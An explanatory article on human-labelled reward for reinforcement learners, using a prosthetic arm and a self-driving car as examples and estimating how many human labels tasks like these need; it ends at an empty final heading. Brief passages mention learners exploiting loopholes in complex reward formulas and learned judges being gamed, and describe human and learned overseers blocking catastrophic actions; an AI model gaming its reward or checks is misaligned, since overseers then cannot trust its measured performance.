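# Human-labelled reward for prosthetic limbs, self-driving cars and other complex tasks: why it does not scale and what could replace it

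## What it means for a person to supply the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that rates what it did, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. In chess, the rules determine who won, and that result supplies the reward. No such rules exist for a prosthetic arm reaching for a cup or a car turning across traffic, so someone has to decide where the reward comes from. One option is to have a person watch the program and rate what it does.

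### States, actions and returns

*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) describes training a simulated robotic arm to respond to a person's muscles. The arm stood in for a myoelectric prosthesis, an artificial limb that reads the electrical activity of muscles at the skin and turns it into movement. The learner controlled two joints, the elbow and the wrist.

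The *state* is the situation as the learner represents it at one moment. For this arm, it consisted of two joint angles and two muscle signals. Each signal was the difference in activity between opposing muscle groups, such as the biceps and triceps. The *action* is what the learner does in a state, which here meant setting a velocity for each joint. A state and the action taken in it form a *state-action pair*, the smallest unit to which a person can assign a reward. The arm's controller chose a new action for every five milliseconds of recorded muscle data, or 200 pairs a second.

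In the other running example, which is invented, a car waits at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. The state might include the car's position and speed, the distance and speed of each approaching car, and whether someone is stepping onto the crossing. The car has three possible actions, which are to pull out, creep forward or wait, although real cars steer and brake by varying amounts.

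A *policy* is the rule a learner uses to pick an action in each state, and learning changes this rule. Policies often give each action a probability instead of fixing one choice, so that the learner sometimes tries actions other than the most probable one.

The *reward* rates a single state-action pair. What the learner tries to make large, though, is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

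return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Pilarski and colleagues set it to 0.99. At 200 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for only about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one. The sum matters because a good moment can lead to a bad one. For example, pulling out gets a car moving straight away but may force an oncoming driver to brake hard two seconds later.

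Nobody knows the return in advance, so learning algorithms work with averages. The *value* of a state, written V(s), is the average return from that state onwards if the learner keeps to its policy. The *action-value*, Q(s, a), is the average return if the learner first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. The difference between them is the *advantage*, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, define as

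A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

or, in words, how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average in that state. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the average return at the junction is 2 for pulling out, 6 for creeping forward and 8 for waiting.

| Action | Average return | Advantage if the car nearly always pulls out | Advantage if the car nearly always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | 2 | about 0 | about −6 |
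| Creep forward | 6 | about +4 | about −2 |
| Wait | 8 | about +6 | about 0 |

Creeping forward has the same consequences in both cases, but its advantage changes sign because the car's habits have changed. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar pattern in human trainers, whose approval or disapproval of an action depended on how the learner had been behaving before. Someone who presses a button marked "good" may mean "better than usual", in which case an algorithm that treats the press as a reward is learning from the wrong quantity.

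### A formula, a demonstration or an observer

Evans's *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* lists three ways to tell a reinforcement learner what to do. Someone can write the reward as a formula before learning starts, the learner can work from demonstrations, or a person can give the reward while the learner acts.

Pilarski and colleagues first used a formula to calculate the reward. The arm received +1 whenever both joints were within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of their target angles and −0.5 at all other times. After 750,000 steps, it stayed in the target zone for most of the test. The formula worked because the experimenters knew the target angles. Pilarski and colleagues give the example of an amputee who wants to zip up a new backpack. The amputee can't supply target angles for this, and even in a clinic it may be hard to translate the wish into control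 settings.

Users want the movement to look natural as well as reach the right posture. People can spot unnatural movement at a glance, but defining natural movement in a formula is much harder. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a paper on animating simulated characters, points out that examples of natural motion are common but the characteristics that make it natural are difficult to identify. Animators have used symmetry, stability and low effort as stand-ins, but these help with only some movements, and someone may have to rebalance them for each new task. Adding more terms is also risky. *PALo* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots, warns that overly complex rewards can themselves lead to unstable or unnatural movement, because the learner finds loopholes in them.

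It is also hard to write a reward formula for driving, where more people are involved. A courteous driver at a junction does not force anyone to brake, but also does not wait so long that the drivers behind start hooting. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as their example of a task where it is hard to specify how to trade off such aims. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) attribute the difficulty to the fact that people understand driving in a busy city through concepts such as "safety", which a formula cannot refer to when the learner starts without them. If the formula omits one consideration, a car can score well while driving in a way that other road users find unacceptable.

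Instead of writing a formula, Abbeel and Ng use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from an expert's behaviour a reward that would explain it. They assume that the expert is maximising a weighted sum of known features, which for a car might include speed and distance to other vehicles. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual weights, but it finds a policy that performs close to the expert's level by the expert's own standard. Peng and colleagues use demonstrations more loosely. They train a classifier to distinguish reference recordings of motion from a simulated character's motion, then reward the character for moving in ways that the classifier labels as reference motion. They also use a simple formula to reward the task itself, such as forward progress, so the three ways of supplying a reward can be combined.

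Demonstrations need somebody who can perform the behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, which people would find hard to steer through the task. The movement of a prosthetic arm can be partly demonstrated, because an amputee with one sound arm can use it to show the posture they want. But a demonstration of the learner's actual outputs would have to give the right pair of joint velocities for every muscle reading, 200 times a second, and nobody knows those velocities.

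Demonstrations of left turns at the junction are plentiful, but learning from them has other weaknesses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes, among others, that behaviour alone does not reliably identify the reward behind it and that a learner struggles to outperform the person it copies. People also often act differently from how they would want a machine to act. An impatient driver, for example, may well want a patient car. Evans adds that people err in systematic ways. An algorithm that assumes people choose near-optimally will conclude that someone who smokes every week and wishes to quit wants to smoke. However, Evans also reports that a modified algorithm that allows for such biases can recover the true preferences.

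The remaining option is for a person to watch the behaviour and judge it. This suits behaviour that people can recognise but can neither define nor perform. It rests on an assumption stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper notes exceptions, such as tasks whose only output is yes or no. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) adds harder tasks, such as running a public transit system, where a person may be unable to judge the learner's performance meaningfully. The assumption looks fairly safe for a prosthetic arm or a car at a junction, where a passenger can recognise a rude turn after experiencing it. Christiano and colleagues needed only about an hour of human feedback to train a program to drive with the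 flow of traffic in a video game, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward.

In Pilarski and colleagues' other experiment, a person supplied the reward in the simplest way, by watching and judging. The user saw the simulated arm with the target posture drawn over it, and pressed one key to approve (+0.5) or another to disapprove (−0.5). If the user pressed neither, the reward was zero. After 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of the user's time, the arm tracked its targets for most of the test. The task was easy in some respects, because the muscle recordings came from one able-bodied person alternating between three postures, and the learner was trained on each joint separately before moving both.

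### Every possible pair, or only the pairs that occur

A *label* is one human judgement recorded for training, whether a key press, a score or a choice between two alternatives. "Label everything" can mean two very different amounts of work.

Take every possible pair for the arm. Strictly speaking there is no finite number, since angles and muscle signals vary continuously, but the experiment suggests a reasonable grid. The finest division in Pilarski and colleagues' controller cut each of the four state variables into 20 bins, which makes 20⁴ = 160,000 states. The simulated motors accepted whole-number commands from −1023 to 1023, so each joint had 2,047 options. That gives

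160,000 × 2,047² ≈ 6.7 × 10¹¹

or about 670 billion state-action pairs, for an arm with two moving joints. In the run with human reward the learner visited at most 300,000 of them, fewer than one in two million.

Krueger and colleagues observe that a person who gives rewards during learning needs to judge only the pairs that the learner visits, not all 670 billion. Most of the traffic arrangements that a car's sensors could describe will never occur at the junction, so no one needs to label them. This greatly reduces the work, but Krueger and colleagues warn that what remains may still be laborious and costly. The work also changes as the car learns. A car that has stopped pulling out into small gaps begins to meet situations that come from waiting, such as a light turning red with the car halfway across the line, and the old labels may not cover those.

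A person can also judge behaviour that has not happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* introduces ReQueST, a method that generates imagined behaviour and asks the user to judge it. For example, someone could mark a collision at a junction as bad without any car having to crash. The method needs a model that can produce plausible starting states and predict the result of each action, and such a model can be difficult to learn in visually complex environments.

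Even in the arm experiment, the user did not label every state-action pair the learner visited. People take a good part of a second to react, and the learner acted every five milliseconds, so most steps passed without a key press. To compensate, the algorithm passed part of the credit for each press back to earlier actions. This was a first answer to the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which past actions a judgement was about. The algorithm also described the state through overlapping grids, some coarse and some fine, so that a press in one state changed the learner's behaviour in similar states too. The learner was therefore already generalising from few judgements to many situations, but it did so within the policy and the value estimates and did not keep the presses after using them.

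### Letting a model stand in for the person

A *reward model* generalises from human labels separately from the policy. It is a function, now usually a neural network, that engineers fit to the labels and then use to predict the reward for behaviour that no person has labelled. The policy can learn from as many of these predictions as it needs, while people add new labels only occasionally. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating *what* to achieve from *how* to achieve it. People's labels train the reward model on what to achieve, and the policy can practise how to achieve it for millions of steps with nobody watching. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this separation also lets engineers evaluate the reward model on its own. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions with its environment. However, the reward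 model's predictions can be wrong, and a policy that trains on wrong predictions will learn the mistakes.

The case for such a model is that nobody can label every state-action pair in a realistic task, so something must generalise from a few labels to the rest. Even a two-jointed arm has too many possible pairs to label. Whether a person could label every pair the learner actually visits is more debatable, since a user trained the arm's controller directly in under ten minutes. Christiano and colleagues class that experiment among methods that learn only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback, and they judge this infeasible for something like an Atari game, where a good policy takes thousands of hours of experience. Leike and colleagues say more mildly that feedback on every interaction is "usually not practical". How far either judgement applies to prosthetic limbs and self-driving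 cars depends on how many pairs a learner visits before it performs well, and on how fast a person can judge them.

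## Counting the labels a task would need

The human time that a task demands is the number of labels multiplied by the time each label takes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wrote this as a formula to estimate how long a person would have to watch over a reinforcement learner:

C = t × N

The total human time, C, is the number of labels, N, multiplied by the average time a person needs for one label, t. At 0.8 seconds each, 20,000 labels take 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours.

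Some labels are worth far more than others. A thousand labels from an empty road say almost nothing about what a bad left turn looks like. For rare events of this kind, Saunders and colleagues split N into two factors:

C = t × ρ × N_cat

N_cat is the number of examples of the event needed for training ("cat" is short for catastrophe). ρ (rho) is the number of observations a person reviews for each one that contains the event. If one observation in 500 shows a bad turn, ρ is 500, and a person must review 50,000 observations to find 100 bad turns.

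### Four hours of Pong, or 110 days

Saunders and colleagues wanted a program to learn Atari games without ever making an error they had defined as catastrophic. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. They chose errors that a person can avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. Many errors are harder to judge. For example, a player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

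For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of the game, which was slowed down so that they could keep up. Whenever the learner was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the learner received a penalty. The software stored each state-action pair with a label for whether the person had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. The Blocker is narrower than a reward model because it identifies only unacceptable actions, and the game's score supplied the rest of the reward. Like a reward model, though, it extends a person's labels to pairs that the person never saw.

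Learners with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the learners in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

For Pong, Saunders and colleagues give t as 0.8 seconds, ρ as 166 and N_cat as 120. Multiplied together, these come to 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours. The bill was this low because a beginner blunders constantly. After about 200,000 frames the learner had mostly stopped entering the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with a learner that was already this careful, the sum would have been

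0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds

or about 110 days, for the same 120 examples of the same simple rule. Those are days of 24 hours. Someone working eight-hour shifts would need 333 of them.

Labelling also takes a lot of human time when the dangerous places are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player explores rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the learning agents of 2017 might take 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, and that watching those frames would take a person at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the rate in the Pong experiment, it would take about two and a half years.

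Saunders and colleagues tested whether the person could stop blocking the learner once it had been taught to avoid catastrophes. The learner still received large penalties for catastrophes, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong they traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Long after the learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. Something therefore has to keep judging the learner's actions, and the Blocker could do so with no new labels. The Pong Blocker also worked unchanged on other learners, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. For a concept this simple, one set of human labels can serve many learners.

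Road Runner was harder. An early version of its Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the learner reached situations unlike those in the labelled set, and the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The 20 minutes added little to the 4.5 hours, so rechecking old labels can be a much better use of time than collecting new ones. The formula does not account for this because it counts a wrong label the same as a right one.

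### The possible pairs of an arm

The earlier count of 670 billion possible pairs for the simulated arm treats every motor command as a separate choice. A more lenient count keeps the 20 steps for each of the four state dimensions that Pilarski and colleagues used, and assumes that ten speeds per joint are enough. The ten is a guess, chosen to be generous to the labeller. It gives

20⁴ × 10² = 160,000 × 100 = 16 million pairs

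At 0.8 seconds each, a person would need 148 days without sleep to label them all, or nearly two years of ordinary working hours.

If the arm also had a hand that opens and closes, the state would need the hand's position and probably another muscle signal, and the action would need a third speed. These additions would multiply the number of pairs by 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000, bringing the total to 64 billion. Labelling them would take about 1,600 years.

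With a coarser grid of 10 steps per state dimension instead of 20, the two-joint arm has a million pairs, which a person could label in a little over nine days. Adding the hand raises the total to a billion pairs and the labelling time to 25 years. Each extra dimension multiplies the total, so after a few more joints, any grid fine enough to be useful would take too long to label.

Nobody would really label an arm this way, since a label on one cell of the grid can help predict the labels of neighbouring cells. The calculation gives the number of labels needed without that kind of generalisation.

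### The pairs a car actually visits

For the car, we can count state-action pairs that actually occurred. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an average of 15 miles an hour, including time spent at red lights, that is about 18 million hours of driving. At ten decisions a second, it comes to about 650 billion state-action pairs. Both the speed and the decision rate are rough assumptions, and an average of 30 miles an hour would halve the total.

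Saunders and colleagues assumed that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to process one observation. The table applies both that minimum and the 0.8 seconds they measured to the arm and the car, with the labeller working 24 hours a day.

| What the person labels | Pairs | Time at 0.8 s each | Time at 0.1 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible pair, two-joint arm | 16 million | 148 days | 19 days |
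| Every possible pair, arm with a hand added | 64 billion | 1,600 years | 200 years |
| Every visited pair, Waymo's driverless miles | 650 billion | 16,500 years | 2,060 years |

If a car makes ten decisions a second and each label takes 0.1 seconds, labelling every decision takes as long as the driving did. At 0.8 seconds per label, it takes eight times as long.

The figure of 650 billion labels is based on miles covered by a car that could already drive, so it is not a fair estimate of the number needed to teach one. Waymo (2026) equates the distance to over 300 human lifetimes of driving, and people learn to drive in a small part of one. A fairer test is how much driving one employee could label. In a working year of 2,000 hours, at 0.8 seconds a label, one person could produce 9 million labels. These would cover 250 hours on the road, or 3,750 miles, which is less than many people drive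 in a year.

Hiring more people shortens the wait but does not change C. According to an earlier update from Waymo, its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. On the same assumptions, keeping up with that pace would take about 53,000 people labelling for 40 hours a week.

Nearly all of these labels would be for uneventful driving. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in a million shows a car turning across a gap that is too small. Collecting 120 examples, as in Pong, would then require 120 million labels and about three years of uninterrupted work. ρ grows further as the car improves, so the labels that matter most take more work to collect.

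### One hour in a racing game

Some researchers have labelled densely anyway. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained a program to steer in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing game. The program received only the images on the screen, not the game's internal record of where the car was, so Hilleli and El-Yaniv could not write a reward based on, say, the distance to the edge of the road. They used a human driving instructor's judgement instead.

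The instructor's rule was that the car should stay in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road. Frames with the car in that lane were labelled "good" (+1) and all others "bad" (−1). The label depended only on the state, not on what the car did next. About 30,000 frames, from roughly an hour of driving, were used to train and test a reward network that predicts the label from the image.

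Giving 30,000 labels in an hour means spending 0.12 seconds on each, close to the minimum that Saunders and colleagues allow. This rate is plausible here because the car stays in one lane for many frames in a row, so one judgement can cover all of them. It would be much harder to reach if each frame needed a separate judgement.

The trained network matched the instructor's labels on 97 per cent of held-out frames. Hilleli and El-Yaniv then trained a second network on a fifth of the data, roughly 6,000 labels, and its accuracy was only 66 per cent. When they used each network to train a policy, the one trained with the less accurate network drove worse. So 6,000 labels were too few, even for a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

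The policy then practised for 3.5 million frames, or about four days, with the better network supplying the reward, so the instructor was no longer needed. A person labelling all those frames at 0.8 seconds each would have needed 32 days. The policy learned to keep to its lane, although it had started from two hours of driving in which the human driver ignored lane markings altogether. The strongest point in favour of the method is that the instructor taught the program something the demonstrations did not contain.

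Hilleli and El-Yaniv also trained a separate network to recognise danger. To provide examples, the instructor alternated between driving safely and deliberately driving along or off the edge of the road. In the formula, this lowers ρ because the instructor produces the rare event on purpose instead of waiting for it. Whenever the network classified a state as unsafe, a policy copied from human driving took control. Early in training, this reduced accidents from 67 to 47 per 15,000 frames (about 25 minutes of driving), a rate acceptable only in a game.

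The task was also much simpler than driving through a city junction. There were no other vehicles, a simple controller held the speed at 50 kilometres an hour, and the program only steered. Hilleli and El-Yaniv measured driving quality by the reward network's own output, so a mistake in the network would not have shown up in the score. They expected reward models for highly complex tasks to be difficult to build.

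### 800,000 steps of mathematics

The best-known large collection of step labels comes from work on language models, the programs behind chatbots. When such a model solves a mathematical problem, it writes out its reasoning, and each step can count as an action. A reward model that scores each step is called a *process reward model*. Scoring only the final answer takes less work but doesn't show which step went wrong.

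In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. OpenAI's model trained with step labels solved 78 per cent of a representative sample of test problems from MATH, a challenging mathematics dataset. At least for this task, supervising the steps worked significantly better than supervising only the answers.

800,000 labels would cover 22 hours of driving at ten decisions a second, or 67 minutes of use for a prosthetic arm that acts 200 times a second. Mathematics is a more favourable case because a solution has few steps and each one carries a lot of meaning, but nobody can check a line of algebra in 0.8 seconds. Assuming 30 seconds per step, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of one person's working time.

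*MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on mathematical problems that include images, describes this kind of manual labelling as costly, slow and hard to scale, especially when it requires experts. Researchers have found several ways to produce step labels without people. In one, which *MM-PRM* calls Monte Carlo estimation, a language model completes a partly finished solution many times. The label for the last step of that partial solution is the proportion of completions that reach the right answer. The step was probably sound if seven out of eight do, but probably not if only one does. The method needs the correct final answer and a good deal of computing, but nobody has to judge the individual steps.

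Another way is to have a language model do the labelling. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one to label the work of a system that answers questions by searching through documents. When the researchers checked 50 of the system's attempts by hand, they agreed with 84 per cent of the labels. They also compared the labels with those of a more advanced model using kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for the reasoning in between. *PRO-Step* attributes the last figure to how subjective it is to judge whether a piece of reasoning adds something useful, and points out that such steps made up only a tenth of the comparison. Judgements about courtesy on the road are subjective too, so automated labels for them may also be unreliable.

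Logic can also provide the label. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a step is correct if it is valid given the steps before it, and the training data record which facts and which rule each step relies on. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared specification of the kinds of input and output the operation should have. The paper argues that a learned judge can be gamed, whereas this check needs no step labels and makes no predictions.

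These methods can replace human labelling time with computer time because mathematical answers and programs can be checked against something definite. Monte Carlo estimation needs a way to restart from the middle of an attempt and an automatic test of how the attempt ended. A driving simulator could supply the restarts and detect a crash, but there is no automatic test for whether a turn was considerate. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* acknowledges a related difficulty for language models that act as agents, where it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct and one has to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

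### What would bring the total down

An obvious objection to the grid calculation is that only visited pairs need labels, which greatly reduces N for the arm. The learner visited at most 300,000 pairs, which would take 67 hours to label at 0.8 seconds each, compared with 148 days for the lenient grid. For a task of that size, labelling only the visited pairs is quite feasible.

Labelling only the pairs a policy visits helps less with the car, because its 650 billion pairs are already visited ones. Nobody can list the visited pairs in advance, either. The Road Runner learner reached the new situations that caused it trouble long after the person had stopped labelling. A reward model also needs examples of bad pairs to tell good from bad, and a policy that behaves well seldom visits them.

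A second reply is that learners now need less experience, which also lowers N. If a modern program could find all the ledges in Montezuma's Revenge in one million frames (an invented figure) instead of 100 million, a person would have to watch for nine days instead of two and a half years. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a more efficient learner can also increase the time a person must spend. It quickly learns to avoid catastrophes, so ρ goes up, and the person has to sit through more safe behaviour to collect the same number of bad examples.

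Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Look Before You Leap*. Their learner builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the next few steps before acting, so it needs less experience than the standard methods they compared it with. Its tasks were to move a puck, a two-part arm or a four-legged "ant" without hitting an obstacle or crossing a boundary. The researchers used the same cost formula. They put t at only about 0.1 seconds, because a person can quickly see whether a puck is inside a forbidden area, and concentrated on reducing N.

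To help keep ρ low, the experimenters hid the penalty for hitting an obstacle during the labelling phase, so that the learner would not learn to avoid it too soon. They also started some attempts close to the obstacle. Labelling still took about three hours for the puck and the arm and about five for the ant. At 0.1 seconds a label, three hours is 108,000 labels, more than five times as many as in Pong. The learner was efficient but still needed many labels, and the experimenters had to slow its learning while they collected them.

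The third reply, that simulation makes experience very easy to collect, is true but does not change the formula, which has no term for the effort of collecting experience. Hilleli and El-Yaniv note that an Atari simulator can train a program 100 times faster than they could train theirs, which had to drive in real time. For a person who labels every frame, a faster simulator only means more frames to label each hour. Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down during the human phase, which gave up much of the simulator's advantage.

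Simulation helps in other ways. A simulator that exposes its internal state can calculate some rewards itself, such as the distance between the car and the roadside, so people don't have to label those. Engineers can also use it to stage dangerous situations as often as they like, which lowers ρ without putting anyone at risk. Saunders and colleagues suggest training a learner in simulation to look for catastrophes, so that a person sees many of them early.

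The staged situations have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult to achieve. Saunders and colleagues judged in 2017 that simulating people accurately was infeasible for many tasks, because it is hard to predict how someone will change their behaviour in response to a machine. In a left turn across traffic, for example, whether a gap is large enough may depend on whether the oncoming driver sees the car edging out and slows down. If the simulated driver never slows down, a label given in that simulation could teach the car the wrong lesson.

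Fewer visited pairs, quicker learners and better simulators all affect N or its component ρ. The remaining factors are N_cat, which falls if the model that imitates the person can learn from fewer examples, and t, which depends on the person. Lowering one can raise the other. Saunders and colleagues propose that overseers could explain what made an action catastrophic instead of only blocking it. Each label would take longer, but the model might need far fewer.

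## Whether a person can judge fast enough, and what the judgement means

A person can only score an action after seeing it. *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards* (Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual delay between seeing something and pressing a button as 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, and sometimes longer. The controller of an arm or a car selects many actions in that time, so the learning algorithm has to infer which moment the score refers to. It also has to infer what the score means, because "good" may describe one action, everything that follows from it, or an improvement on the controller's usual behaviour.

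### Ten minutes with the simulated arm

Pilarski and colleagues ran into this delay in their arm experiment. They asked a volunteer to reach, relax or retract an arm at ten-second intervals, and recorded the muscle activity for about five minutes on each of two days. They used one recording for training and the other for testing. During training, the software replayed the muscle signals in a loop while a user watched and pressed the keys.

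The learner was an *actor-critic* algorithm. The actor is the policy. It has a preferred velocity for each joint in each state, and picks the actual velocity at random from a bell curve around that preference. The critic estimates V(s), the value of each state. After every step, the algorithm calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ is the new state. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic had predicted, and the actor's preference then moves towards the velocity it has just tried. A negative δ moves the preference away. The width of the bell curve changes as well. It started at 1,023, the size of the largest motor command, so at first the arm moved almost at random. By the end of training it had shrunk to less than 1 for the relaxed posture. For the other two postures it was still in the hundreds, which left some jitter in the movement.

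Pilarski and colleagues found that first training each joint separately for 100,000 steps sped up learning and made the user's job easier.

If the user watched all 300,000 steps in under ten minutes, the learner took at least

300,000 ÷ 600 = 500 steps a second

and labelling every step would have meant 500 labels a second. At the recordings' own pace of 200 steps a second, the run would have lasted 25 minutes. So either the simulation ran faster than real time or the user watched only part of it. Nobody could keep up with either rate. At 0.8 seconds a label, the time Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, a person could give 750 labels in ten minutes, or one for every 400 steps.

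In some postures, the trained arm consistently settled a little too high or too low. Pilarski and colleagues attributed this largely to the user, who judged by eye how well the arm was doing. Relying on the user's judgement is an advantage for an amputee with a personal idea of a comfortable posture, but it produces labelling errors when someone needs the arm at an exact angle. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish between these two cases.

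### Spreading one press over many steps

The algorithm stretches each key press over more than one step. A decaying reward trace works forwards in time, by giving each step a fixed fraction of the previous step's reward:

r(t+1) = 0.01 × r(t) + any new press

The factor of 0.01 looks wrong. It would shrink a press of 0.5 to 0.005 after five milliseconds and to 0.00005 after ten, so the trace would add only about 1 per cent to the press. Yet Pilarski and colleagues say the trace was meant to bridge the gap between human reactions, which take seconds, and learning steps, which take milliseconds. They also report that the policy did not settle without it. A factor of 0.99 would fit this description much better, because 13 per cent of the press would remain after 200 steps, or one second. Perhaps 0.01 is the share of the reward lost at each step rather than the share kept, but that is a guess.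 *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) gives the same formula for a later experiment, so any misprint would have had to carry over from one paper to the other.

An *eligibility trace* assigns credit backwards in time, using a running record of recent states and actions. The algorithm multiplies older entries by a factor λ (lambda) at every step, so they fade. When δ arrives, the algorithm adjusts its response to each recent state in proportion to what remains in the record. Pilarski and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so an action five steps back, or 25 milliseconds, receives 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, of the credit that the latest action receives. Even a reaction time of 0.2 seconds covers 40 steps. With these settings, nearly all the credit for a press went to actions that came after the behaviour the user was judging.

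The arm probably learned anyway because its task was slow. The volunteer held each posture for ten seconds, so the arm's state had often barely changed in the half-second before the key press. The critic also helped, because a discount factor of 0.99 lets the value of a state reflect rewards up to about a hundred steps later. By contrast, a car crossing a junction at 30 kilometres an hour moves about four metres in half a second. If the algorithm credits the wrong half-second, it may reward the car for braking in the middle of the oncoming lane.

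### Working out which moment a press was about

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, model the trainer's delay probabilistically. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fits an early kind of reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would score action a in state s. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted score. It does not add up future scores, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences.

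When steps come quickly, TAMER divides each press among recent steps. The experimenter first chooses a curve, f, that describes how likely each reaction time is. A step's credit is the area under the curve for the period when that step was happening:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the end of the step to its start, with x counted backwards from the press

The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, the credit is divided as follows.

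| When the step happened | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 37.5% |

TAMER then compares the press with the score its model predicts for this mixture of steps, and uses the difference to correct the model. For an arm with a step every five milliseconds, the same curve would divide the credit for each press among 80 steps, at 1.25 per cent each. The credit is imprecise, but it goes to the right half-second.

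Nineteen people trained Mountain Car learners. Over the first five attempts, these did better on average than a standard reinforcement learner that received the task's own reward, but the best-tuned standard learner then caught up. In Tetris, the learner placed less than one piece a second, and trainers could score each placement. Nine people brought their learners to an average of 66 completed lines by the third game. Other methods had reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Human scores therefore sped up early learning but limited how well the learner eventually played. Most trainers stopped scoring by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the play further.

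The right delay curve depends on the task. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that learns from screen images, and had nine people train it to play an Atari bowling game. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so they pressed two to four seconds after the throw. A curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, with most of its area in the last second, gives about 1 per cent of the credit to moments more than two seconds before the press. Warnell and colleagues used a flat curve that reached back four seconds, which gives those moments more than half. The learners did better with the flat curve, although different people trained the two groups. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that a delay of one step, just over a second,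 suited their trainers in Minecraft, a three-dimensional game.

Each bowling trainer made about 1,000 presses in 15 minutes, or roughly one for every 25 steps. Warnell and colleagues stored the presses and trained the network on them repeatedly, so each press contributed more to the training than in the original TAMER. They had also trained the network beforehand to compress the images, which required no human labels. Six of the nine learners beat their own trainer's score at the game, and the other three matched it. This is good evidence that people can judge a task better than they can perform it. But bowling suits this kind of training unusually well, because a throw involves few important decisions and the trainer can see from the fallen pins within seconds how good they were.

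### Good, or better than usual?

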